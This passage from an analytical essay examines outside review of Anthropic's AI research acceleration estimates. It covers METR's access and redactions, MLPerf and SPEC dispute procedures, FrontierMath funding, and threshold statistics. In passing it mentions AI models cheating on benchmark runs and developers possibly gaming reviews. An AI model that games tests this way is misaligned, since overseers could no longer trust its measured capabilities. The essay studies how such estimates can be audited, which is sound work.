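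Brinsa reports that METR controlled its methods and conclusions and had more access than it expected. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked entirely from records and interviews. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not check for itself whether Anthropic had tested them well or whether the models had cheated. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from misaligned AI agents, Anthropic and three other companies had given it access to internal models, including their raw reasoning. Re-running even a small sample of the benchmarks would have made the acceleration estimate easier to trust.

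METR also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety, but Anthropic withdrew this check before METR had reached a conclusion. That split could matter for the estimate as well as for safety, because a company could improve its models faster just by moving chips from safety to capabilities experiments.

METR disclosed a conflict of interest too. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic during or before this period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

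### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR reports that it could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

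A reader would need these parts to judge how much of the speedup came from AI and whether it will continue. For example, estimates of algorithmic progress could have helped test the labour exponent in the acceleration formulas. Publishing the redacted evidence would have let other experts offer their own interpretations, but it would not have settled the argument, because METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it.

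Anthropic says the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it.

The explanation is plausible, because a company that learned which bottlenecks Anthropic had overcome could direct its own researchers to the same ones, and faster progress across the industry is the danger the threshold is meant to detect. But the information is also valuable to Anthropic, and an outsider cannot tell how much each redaction protects the public rather than the company.

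A committee of the British House of Commons tested this explanation by asking for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reasons not to publish the material, but argued that it could still show the material to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

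Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic's reason supports withholding information from competitors, but not from a committee that can keep it secret. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but it could reduce that risk by letting members or their advisers read the report at its offices. Mowshowitz is more tolerant of the redactions, which he considers an acceptable tradeoff for getting the report at all, but he too wants legislators to see the full version and suggests that the US Congress subpoena it.

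Anthropic could probably publish some of the evidence in a less revealing form. It might give the ratio between its current and baseline rates of algorithmic progress without describing the methods behind it, or release figures after a delay. A second evaluator could read the same material under a nondisclosure agreement and reach its own estimate before seeing METR's. Readers would still not see the evidence, but they would know whether two groups had interpreted it the same way.

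### The terms of outside review

METR has worked under different terms in almost every review. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) concerned sabotage by AI models, not acceleration. METR compared the full risk report with the version Anthropic planned to publish. It judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between secrecy and openness, and whether they affected any disagreement with Anthropic. The redactions were fairly small, and METR considered them reasonable.

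METR also gave Anthropic an assurance checklist, a set of questions to confirm assumptions the review depended on. It asked follow-up questions, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. These questions are useful when a company answers honestly, but METR warned at the time that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

The reviews in 2026 had quite different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under an older agreement with much less access than the acceleration team had:

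| METR's review | Main evidence from Anthropic | Anthropic's control over publication | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated R&D, February risk report (published May) | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, other internal documents | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
| Misalignment, August risk report (published October) | The internal risk report | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
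| Acceleration at Anthropic (published November) | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic did not use its veto, but even an unused veto is a problem because readers see only the reviews that are published. They cannot know whether a company has blocked a critical one unless the evaluator is free to tell them. In May, METR was at least free to say publicly that a review was under way, and it said it wanted to move to terms that covered only redactions.

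Anthropic's own policy contains stronger terms. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone there. They must also be approved by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee Anthropic. Reviewers receive the risk report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic can withhold material from them only where the law or its legal rights require it. The reviewers must keep the company's secrets but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also comment on its redactions, using the four criteria that METR used in 2025.

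These terms are mandatory only for a significantly redacted report on a model that Anthropic itself has judged to be over the threshold, though the Trust can request a review at other times. A company that wrongly believed its model was below the threshold would therefore not have to let anyone check, even though an outside check would be most useful then. Anthropic has invited METR's reviews voluntarily, but a less willing developer could adopt the same policy and avoid them.

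The policy has two other checks on the company. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right. At least 200 employees also see the complete risk reports and can report violations anonymously. This may protect better against a deliberately misleading report than any visit by outsiders, since employees know which models they use and would notice if the strongest one were missing.

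### Standards for auditors

Certified TPC auditors work to rules that every vendor has accepted, whereas AI evaluators have had to negotiate terms with each company and have only recently begun to write common ones. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Evaluators can cite the standard when a company offers less, and readers can ask whether an evaluation met it.

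The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, proposed a more ambitious scheme in January 2026. Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Audits at the lowest level are time-limited and depend considerably on what the company provides. At the highest level, auditors would monitor the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it were trying to deceive them. AVERI recommended the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It judged that the technology for the highest levels was not yet ready. METR's acceleration assessment, which relied on Anthropic's records, was well short of the highest level.

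Companies have also begun to describe what they want from evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic and other developers have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

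Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. She argues that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She was writing in a personal capacity about loss of control, but parts of an acceleration claim have the same problem. An auditor could check a claim that a company's index rose 1.9 times as fast in one period as in another, if the company named the models, dates and statistical method. However, there is no agreed procedure for checking a claim that AI caused 80% of the increase. An auditor could judge whether the reasoning behind that figure seems sound, but two competent auditors with the same records could disagree.

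## Settling disputes and keeping judges independent

When two competent auditors disagree about a result, someone has to decide between them. Computer benchmark bodies mostly leave that decision to the competing vendors, who know the tests better than anyone but have money at stake. AI developers have instead relied on outside evaluators who sell no models, although these evaluators often depend on the developers for money, data or goodwill.

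### How MLPerf decides an objection

Every company that enters an MLPerf round has to review at least one other entry. The organisers rank entrants by how many results they submitted and pair them off from the top, so those with the most results review each other. Under MLPerf's rules, the public can't see the results or code until publication.

Suppose an engineer at company A finds that company B's program skips a step of data processing that the reference implementation includes. A files an objection that cites the offending lines of code, the rule they break and, where relevant, the matching lines of the reference. A puts its name on the objection, and other companies can add theirs. If A decides that it was mistaken, it removes its name, and an objection with no names left at the filing deadline lapses. The rest follows a tight schedule, typically like this:

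| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| Friday, week 0 | Companies submit their results |
| Friday, week 1 | Deadline for objections |
| Monday, week 2 | B responds |
| Tuesday, week 2 | The review committee settles the easy cases and asks for information about the hard ones |
| Thursday, week 2 | The committee decides the remaining cases |
| Tuesday, week 3 | The committee finalises all scores |
| Wednesday, week 3 | Final code is due, and companies have their last chance to withdraw results |
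| Wednesday, week 4 | MLCommons publishes the results |

B may admit the problem and fix it. If it doesn't, the case goes to the review committee, which includes a representative of every submitter. The committee tries to reach "grudging consensus" and votes only if that fails. Each submitting organisation has one vote, however many of its people or subsidiaries sit on the committee, and both A and B can vote. Members vote openly, and a simple majority decides between two outcomes. Chairs whose organisations have not submitted anything vote only to break a tie. If none of them can or will vote, a random number generator breaks the tie.

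If the committee upholds the objection, it gives B guidance on an acceptable fix, and A checks the result. If A is still not satisfied, the committee decides at its final meeting whether to accept the fix or ask B to withdraw its entry or move it to the open division. Departing from the written rules, for example to exclude an entry that seems deceptive, takes a two-thirds vote.

The committee may also waive a correction that would change performance by less than 2% in total and would not change the competitive ranking, on the understanding that the company will fix the problem in future rounds. After publication, any MLCommons member can object to a result from a non-compliant entry, but only if fixing the entry would reduce performance by more than 5%. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the objection. If they think it has merit, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest,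 who writes a confidential report of about a page that includes the submitter's response.

A 4% error is therefore too large to waive before publication and too small to justify reopening a result afterwards. A customer choosing between computers can tolerate an uncorrected error of that size, but a 4% correction could lower a developer's acceleration estimate from 2.05x to 1.97x, below Anthropic's threshold. A benchmark body for AI research should therefore waive an error only if correcting it could not move the estimate across a threshold, much as MLPerf refuses to waive errors that affect the ranking.

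MLPerf keeps the committee's agenda, discussions and votes confidential. This makes it easier for companies to show their code to rivals, but outsiders cannot find out how often the committee upholds objections or whether it treats large and small companies alike. The committee's decisions do not set precedents, so one bad ruling does not bind later committees. To make a decision apply in future, the committee has to change the rules.

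### The late submissions of 2022

A dispute over a deadline shows how hard it is to keep a decision from becoming a precedent. In August 2022, some companies submitted their results late to an MLPerf inference round, and the review committee voted on what to do. Arjun Suresh, a member of the working group, then proposed a rule change so that nobody could cite the vote in a later round. The discussion is public in MLCommons' *Late submissions restricted to only extraordinary circumstances*.

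Dilip Sequeira of Nvidia replied that the group had already had this argument. A company had been late in an earlier round, the review had been extremely contentious, and the members had written the current rule in response. All the companies that were late in 2022 had belonged to the group when it wrote the rule. Suresh answered that most submitters did not know the rule, which was in a different document from the one he had checked, and that people rarely vote to enforce a rule they have never heard of. He also asked whether it would be fair to hold a vote for one late company and refuse one to the next. A participant pointed out that committee decisions do not create precedents, but was not sure this would matter in the next round.

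Suresh and Sequeira agreed on a narrower exception. If a fault in MLPerf's checking software prevented a company from uploading its files, the company could send the other submitters a checksum of the finished files. The rules as of May 2024 do not include this exception. They allow a "strictly enforced" grace period of one hour, and up to 72 hours for emergencies such as blizzards.

The stakes were low, since nobody accused the late companies of having worse computers than they claimed. But the members clearly expected others to remember the vote, whatever the rules implied about precedent. AI developers would remember such decisions even better, because the same few would face each other in every round. If a committee let one developer exclude its cheating runs from a time horizon estimate, the others would expect the same treatment. It would be better to publish the reasons for these decisions,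 with company secrets removed, and let later committees depart from them openly.

### SPEC and the Intel compiler

SPEC has no independent auditors for its processor benchmark, CPU 2017, and assumes that testers are honest (SPEC, 2020). It relies on reproducible results and peer review, usually in two-week cycles. SPEC (2024) recommends that a result's main reviewer not work for a vendor of any technology that affects the result's performance. If the committee votes that a result breaks the rules, the company that submitted it can appeal to a steering committee and then to SPEC's board.

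In February 2024, SPEC applied its rule against benchmark-specific optimisations to Intel's compiler. It found that the compiler used prior knowledge of one test program, xalancbmk, and its data to make a change with "narrow applicability". SPEC stopped publishing results that used the optimisation and added a note to those already published. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported well over 2,000 affected results, and Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* put the number above 2,600.

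SPEC's note omitted the analysis behind its conclusion, but outsiders could find supporting evidence in the published scores. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared two servers with almost identical processor cores. The newer one ran at higher clock speeds, and its maker had used a later compiler version that lacked the optimisation. It was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk. This comparison was possible only because SPEC publishes a separate score for each program and the compiler version.

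According to the technology site Phoronix, as cited by Tom's Hardware, the optimisation could raise the overall score by 9%. That score is a geometric mean of ten programs, so if the whole gain came from xalancbmk, that program must have run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.4). This is less extreme than the matrix300 case, but a 9% gain is still enough to decide a close contest between two servers.

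The ruling came late. The optimisation was in compiler versions 2022.0 to 2023.0, and most of the affected results dated from 2022. Intel had already removed it from the version that server makers used for its next generation of processors. ServeTheHome suspected that someone had found the problem well before SPEC added the notes. Many customers had presumably bought their servers by then.

The penalty was also milder than SPEC's policy allows. When a published result breaks the rules, SPEC usually replaces the scores with "NC", for non-compliant, and explains why at the top of the page. In this case, it left the scores visible "for historical reference", though news reports called the results invalidated, which fairly describes the effect on their credibility. SPEC may have been lenient because server makers such as HPE had submitted many of the results using a compiler supplied by Intel,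 and might not have known about the optimisation.

A late correction was still worth making for CPU 2017 because SPEC did not retire the benchmark until November 2026. AI benchmarks do not last nearly as long, and if a ruling took a year, the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. A benchmark body for AI research would need to decide within weeks, as MLPerf does, and reopen the case if better evidence appeared later. It should also keep old results visible, as SPEC does, because acceleration estimates depend on them.

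### Rivals as judges

MLPerf openly accepts that its judges are biased. Its review committee relies on a "balance of interests" instead of avoiding conflicts of interest, so members vote even on objections to their own submissions. MLPerf calls this a practical response to the fact that submitters' competitors are also on the committee. If company A objects to company B's submission, A will probably vote against it and B for it, but the other companies have reason to want a sensible ruling because they may be in B's position next time. This arrangement also lets all the people who best understand the code take part.

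The balance depends on having many voters. With 21 submitters, B's vote for itself hardly matters, because an objection can succeed with the support of 11 of the other 20. With only three submitters, both of the others would have to vote against B. SPEC's committees start with a stricter rule that a motion needs more than two thirds of the votes. With three voters, that means all three, so a company that could vote on its own case could never lose. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, so a committee of these developers would be close to this situation.

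Judges with no stake in the result avoid the problem, and MLPerf itself uses one when it reopens a published result. But someone has to pay these judges and give them the evidence. Epoch AI and METR, two AI evaluation groups that sell no models of their own, show how this dependence can create new conflicts.

### Who owned FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Many people assumed that Epoch kept the problems from every AI company. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that Epoch had paid mathematicians to write problems without telling them the money came from OpenAI. By then, OpenAI's model o3 had set a record on the benchmark.

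Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of Epoch's agreement with OpenAI, which had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the funder, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. However, the agreement had not prevented Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for the work.

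Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about its partnership with OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. He described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. OpenAI said that it had not used them to guide the development of o3. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check. OpenAI could also have gained from the problems without training on them, for instance by using them to choose between versions of a model.

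A holdout set helps, but 50 problems are too few to detect a modest advantage. Suppose a model could solve 25% of the problems in both the holdout set and the other 250 or so without an unfair advantage. The difference between its two scores would have a standard error of almost 7 percentage points, so a gap of less than 13 points could easily be chance. OpenAI had the holdout questions, so it could also have paid mathematicians to solve them.

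The secrecy may also have made the benchmark less accurate. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a major update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Rival developers would have had good reason to look for those errors, especially any that favoured OpenAI, but Epoch could not show them the commissioned problems without OpenAI's permission. Sharing the problems would have let the rivals train on them too, so an outside panel of mathematicians might have been a better reviewer.

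Epoch had no model to sell and was free to publish any score, but one of the companies it was testing owned the test. A benchmark body for AI research can avoid this problem by owning its tasks, taking money from several developers or none, and publishing the terms before anyone starts work. Epoch has since promised to disclose its sponsors and their access to data, but it still describes OpenAI as having exclusive access to part of FrontierMath.

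### METR's need for access

News reports often treat METR as a neutral judge. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) cited "an independent monitoring group" for the estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as before. METR does not sell AI models and has published conclusions that companies disliked. But AI companies have given METR access to their models and free tokens for using them, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

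In its report on the risk from misaligned agents at four companies, METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that this had influenced its decisions. It let companies leave the exercise without a public announcement, set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims. METR still kept control of the final text. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication for notice rather than approval, and made only minor edits in response.

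Letting companies withdraw quietly could bias what the public learns, even if everything published is accurate. A company that expected a bad report could leave, and readers would see only the companies that stayed. METR may have been right to offer this option in a pilot, since some companies might otherwise have refused to take part. In a permanent system, the evaluator should publish the list of participants at the start so that readers would notice if one withdrew.

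METR deserves credit for disclosing all this, but disclosure does not make it less dependent. If a company can end an evaluator's access at any time, the evaluator has a reason to hold back criticism. Companies could reduce that pressure by promising several years of access and letting an outside body decide whether they have good grounds to end it. Evaluators could also pay for their own tokens, and a grant could easily replace a few free ones, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model.

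### Could rival developers check each other?

The case for copying MLPerf starts from this weakness. Rival developers do not need each other's goodwill, and they have the expertise to notice a suspicious result. The argument that a consortium of developers could keep acceleration estimates honest has four premises:

1. Rivals gain by exposing each other's errors.
2. They can see the evidence they need to find those errors.
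3. The benchmark measures what is at stake in the decision.
4. The consortium's sanctions cost an offender more than it gains.

All four premises hold fairly well for computer vendors. A vendor may win a sale by exposing a rival's inflated result, and it can read the rival's code. Customers want the speed that the test measures, and losing a published result is embarrassing. Each premise is weaker for AI research.

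Developers have a reason to expose a competitor that understates its acceleration, because they gain an advantage if that competitor has to accept expensive safeguards. But they also share an interest in lenient rules. If a change of method would lower every company's estimate from 2.1x to 1.8x, the developers might all vote for it, leaving no rival to object. They could also tacitly agree not to file difficult objections, and such an agreement is easier to maintain among three companies than among twenty.

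Developers will sometimes have different interests because they reach thresholds at different times. Anthropic has declared that it met its own threshold, so it now has a reason to want strict tests for everyone else. But a benchmark body shouldn't rely on such differences to keep standards strict. It could let developers file objections and argue their cases, while people with no stake in the outcome write the rules and vote. Developers would then have the same reason to look for errors as MLPerf's submitters do, but they couldn't agree among themselves on a lenient standard.

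Antitrust law is another reason to separate these roles. Competitors can usually develop a common test together, but an agreement between them to limit what they produce is a classic antitrust violation. If a committee of developers ruled that one of them had to slow down, the ruling would look like such an agreement. Regular exchanges of confidential research plans could also cause legal trouble. SPEC includes antitrust compliance in its guidelines for handling information, even though its members only compare computers. Developers would face less legal risk if they commented on whether a measurement followed published rules and had no part in deciding what the company being measured should do about the result.

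MLPerf's submitters show each other all their code and accept that most of it will become public. Under the same rules, an AI developer would have to reveal how its internal models work, how much computing power it uses and which research problems it has solved. Anthropic withheld much of this from readers of METR's report, so it is very unlikely to share it with a competitor such as OpenAI.

The best reply is to have rivals ask the questions and an independent investigator examine the answers. For example, OpenAI's engineers might suspect that Anthropic had tested its older models with an unusually good scaffold, which would make its acceleration look smaller. They could tell the investigator which settings to check without seeing the results themselves. This would preserve only some of the rivals' expertise. MLPerf's reviewers often find problems in code they had no particular reason to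 suspect, and a less experienced investigator might miss them.

A committee could apply every rule correctly and still certify a score that is weak evidence of acceleration, because research benchmarks leave out so much of research. Disputes about what caused a speedup are even harder to settle. MLPerf requires an objection to cite a line of code and a rule. That isn't possible for someone who thinks AI caused half of Anthropic's speedup rather than the 80% that METR estimated.

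A consortium could still settle the parts of an estimate that rules can cover, such as the baseline dates, the list of models and the treatment of cheating runs. These matter a great deal, as the treatment of cheating did for GPT-5.6 Sol. SPEC's ruling on Intel suggests that a committee can apply a general standard such as "narrow applicability" when nobody has written a precise rule. But SPEC's committee had a compiler to examine, while a committee deciding how much of a speedup came from AI would have to estimate what the company would have achieved without it. Evaluators should publish that estimate as a judgement, with a range, and the consortium should not vote to make it an official figure.

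MLCommons can require a company to take down a misleading advertisement within three business days, and can publicly criticise the company or ban it from submitting results. If the company keeps breaking the advertising rules, MLCommons can permanently mark its results as non-compliant. These penalties work on companies that want to publish high scores. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold might prefer to have no official score, in which case withdrawing its result would reward it.

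The penalty would instead have to require a developer without a valid result to apply the safeguards for the threshold until it produced one. Companies could write this rule into their own safety policies, but they could also remove it later, just as Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold. A law or a contract with large customers would be harder to escape. Without such a rule, the fourth premise fails, and the consortium could do little more than embarrass an offender.

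The consortium model therefore only partly suits AI benchmarks. A benchmark body should involve rival developers, who would be good at finding errors and suggesting tests, but it should not let them vote. They would also need someone else to examine the most sensitive evidence on their behalf.

### Government institutes and licensed evaluators

That person could work for a consortium, a nonprofit, a government or a private evaluator with a licence. The main differences are who pays the judge and what happens if a developer refuses to cooperate:

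| Judge | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of developers | Knows the methods and has reasons to find rivals' errors | Shared interest in lenient rules |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Has no product to sell | Developers can end its access |
| Government institute | Can have public funding and legal powers | Political pressure, and difficulty hiring experts |
| Licensed private evaluator | Can lose its licence for poor work | Developers may choose the most lenient one |

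A government institute is probably the best answer to the problem of access. If a law let it demand records, it would not need to stay on good terms with a company, and it could protect trade secrets as tax authorities and financial regulators do. Without such a law, it would depend on developers much as METR does. The institute could also be biased, because a government that wants its country to lead in AI, or whose armed forces use a company's models, may not welcome a finding that the company should slow down. Letting the institute publish its findings without a minister's approval would help.

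Under a licensing system, private groups do the evaluations, but a public authority decides who is qualified and can withdraw a licence. Licensing could make common rules on conflicts of interest compulsory. The idea became part of a political dispute in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would not require evaluators to be licensed, and that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress.

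There are reasonable arguments against requiring evaluators to hold a licence yet. Few groups can do this work, their methods change every few months, and a licensing authority might require outdated ones. A slow or expensive process could also exclude small nonprofits and leave only large consulting firms. However, a company that would be subject to evaluation is not the best judge of how strictly the law should treat evaluators. Developers share an interest in lenient rules, and that interest is as strong when they address Congress as it would be if they sat on a benchmark committee.

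A licence also would not stop a developer from consulting several evaluators and hiring the one whose estimate it likes best. Suppose the true acceleration is 2.1x and honest evaluators' estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.2. If a developer privately consulted five of them and hired the one with the lowest estimate, the expected figure would be about 1.9x, below a 2x threshold, even though none of the five was biased. Reporting the best of many variants has the same effect, but it raises the figure instead of lowering it. The authority could prevent this by assigning evaluators at random, as MLPerf does when selecting a system to audit, and by requiring them to publish every estimate they complete.

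Doing this properly would cost the companies involved little. METR's assessment of Anthropic took a little over half a person-year. Two evaluators working separately would need roughly one person-year, which a modest fee on all large developers could easily cover. It would be harder to find enough people who understand frontier AI research well enough to question a developer's account and who do not hope to work for a developer later.

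## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

A safety policy requires a yes-or-no answer, but even an honest, well-informed evaluator can usually give only a range of estimates. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026, when estimates of its acceleration came very close to the 2x threshold in its policy.

### From "not yet" to "may imminently meet"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covered the models the company had by 15 July. They included an internal model called Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises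 AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code in the company's products.

Brinsa quotes the public version, in which Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic concluded that it had not met its threshold, though SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment".

Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version, which METR read. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in that version was just below 2x, and that Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

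METR published its review of the report on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, and it also thought those models had plausibly crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came 16 weeks after the date it covered. In that time, a company moving at twice the baseline pace makes more than seven months of ordinary progress.

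Published estimates rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5x or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR published its 1.9x estimate. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus, which Cotra quoted on 6 November, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued that it already had, because METR had found that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast. By the end of the month, in the filing that Zinner quotes, Anthropic had declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

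### Anthropic's reasons for "not yet"

Anthropic had a reasonable case in August. Its best estimate was below 2x, and it believed that any error probably made the figure too high. Its task benchmarks were saturating, as Benzinga also reports, so it had little firm evidence against that belief. It told readers that its confidence had fallen. After seeing the private evidence, METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk itself.

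The threshold is also harder to meet than a doubling of the average rate of progress. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), progress has to be twice as fast as the company's fastest extended stretch without significant help from AI. METR's 1.9x is relative to a 19-month average that included a slow period. If the fastest stretch was 15% faster than that average, the 1.9x would fall to about 1.65x when measured against the policy's baseline. This difference in baselines is the main weakness in Cotra's argument. However, AI may already have been helping during METR's baseline period, which would raise the figure.

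Anthropic also requires that a continuation of the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration". There is better evidence that this requirement is met. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic can fairly be criticised for the difference between the two versions. Readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" will probably imagine a figure like 1.5x. Anthropic could have published "just under 2x, and plausibly over" without revealing any research secrets.

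Anthropic and METR barely disagreed about the number. If the 1.97x had the same relative uncertainty as METR's later estimate, the chance that the true figure was above 2x was about 47%. "Not yet" and "plausibly crossed" are both fair descriptions of a 47% chance, and choosing between them depends on how sure a company must be that it has crossed the threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, it only has to be "plausible" that automation caused the doubling, and further acceleration has to seem "likely", but there is no standard of proof for the doubling itself.

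### Three rules for one estimate

METR's 1.9x, with its 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, can show how much the standard of proof matters. Assume that the error is log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the true acceleration follows a bell curve around the logarithm of 1.9. The upper bound of a 95% interval is 1.96 standard deviations above the centre, so the standard deviation σ is:

σ = ln(2.8 / 1.9) / 1.96 ≈ 0.198

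P(true acceleration > 2) = 1 − Φ(ln(2 / 1.9) / σ) = 1 − Φ(0.26) ≈ 40%

Φ is the probability that a bell-curve error is less than the given number of standard deviations. A perfectly log-normal interval would start at 1.3x rather than METR's 1.5x, but the difference hardly matters because the calculation uses only the part of the curve above 1.9x.

The 40% chance comes from one method of analysis. METR's estimate with all developers included is 1.4x. If that estimate were right and had the same relative uncertainty, the chance would be about 4%. Giving the two methods equal weight yields 22%.

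A company could act when the lower bound of its interval passes 2x, when the central estimate does, or when the upper bound does. To compare these rules, let *p* be the chance that acceleration really exceeds 2x, *M* the cost of a miss (failing to act when it does) and *F* the cost of a false alarm (acting when it doesn't). Acting is the better choice when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

At *p* = 40%, a company should act if a miss is more than 1.5 times as costly as a false alarm. Each rule therefore implies a view of the two costs:

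| Figure that must pass 2x | Chance of a true crossing at which the company acts | Implied costs | Verdict on 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 97.5% | A false alarm is 39 times as costly as a miss | Not crossed |
| Central estimate | 50% | Equal | Not crossed |
| Upper bound | 2.5% | A miss is 39 times as costly as a false alarm | Crossed |

The factor of 39 comes from the statistical convention of using 95% intervals, which nobody chose with AI safety in mind. A policy that requires "strong evidence" of a crossing may come close to the lower-bound rule even if its writers didn't mean to put so much weight on avoiding false alarms.

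The upper-bound rule also gives a company a reason to measure precisely, which is a strong argument for using it where the company does the measuring. With METR's level of uncertainty, the company would have to act when its central estimate reached about 1.36x, and a more precise estimate would let it wait longer. Under the lower-bound rule, it would not act until its central estimate reached about 2.5x, and it could delay further by measuring badly, since more uncertainty reduces the lower bound.

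### What a false alarm costs

How much a false alarm hurts a company depends on what the company has to do in response. An outside review like METR's takes about half a person-year, which is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. Logging all critical development work and monitoring it with AI takes more resources, perhaps about the 20% of computing power that Constantin reported for OpenAI's safeguards. A company that has to halt could lose its position in the market.

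Anthropic argues in the introduction to its policy that a halt could also make the world less safe, because if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". If that is right, a false alarm that stops a careful company harms the public too. But this is an argument against acting alone, and it is much weaker against reviews and logging, which do not slow a company down much.

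Missing a threshold crossing does more harm when progress is faster. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so if it misses a crossing in one report, it may not correct the mistake until the next. At 2x acceleration, six to twelve months of baseline progress would happen in that time, under weaker safeguards than the policy calls for. Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, in which case the same delay would cover even more progress. METR's finding that risks from the July models were low suggests that a miss in July would have done little damage, but a miss a year later might do more.

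Using one rule for every safeguard therefore makes little sense. At a 40% chance that the threshold has been crossed, an outside review is clearly worth having. Whether to halt development is much less clear, and depends on how bad it would be to miss a crossing and on what competitors would do.

### How a 10% bias changes the verdict

Suppose that a favourable choice of models or scaffolds shifts METR's estimate and both of its bounds by 10%:

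| Bias | Reported estimate | Lower-bound rule | Central rule | Upper-bound rule | Apparent chance of exceeding 2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% too low | 1.7x (1.35x to 2.5x) | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed | 21% |
| None | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed | 40% |
| 10% too high | 2.1x (1.65x to 3.1x) | Not crossed | Crossed | Crossed | 59% |

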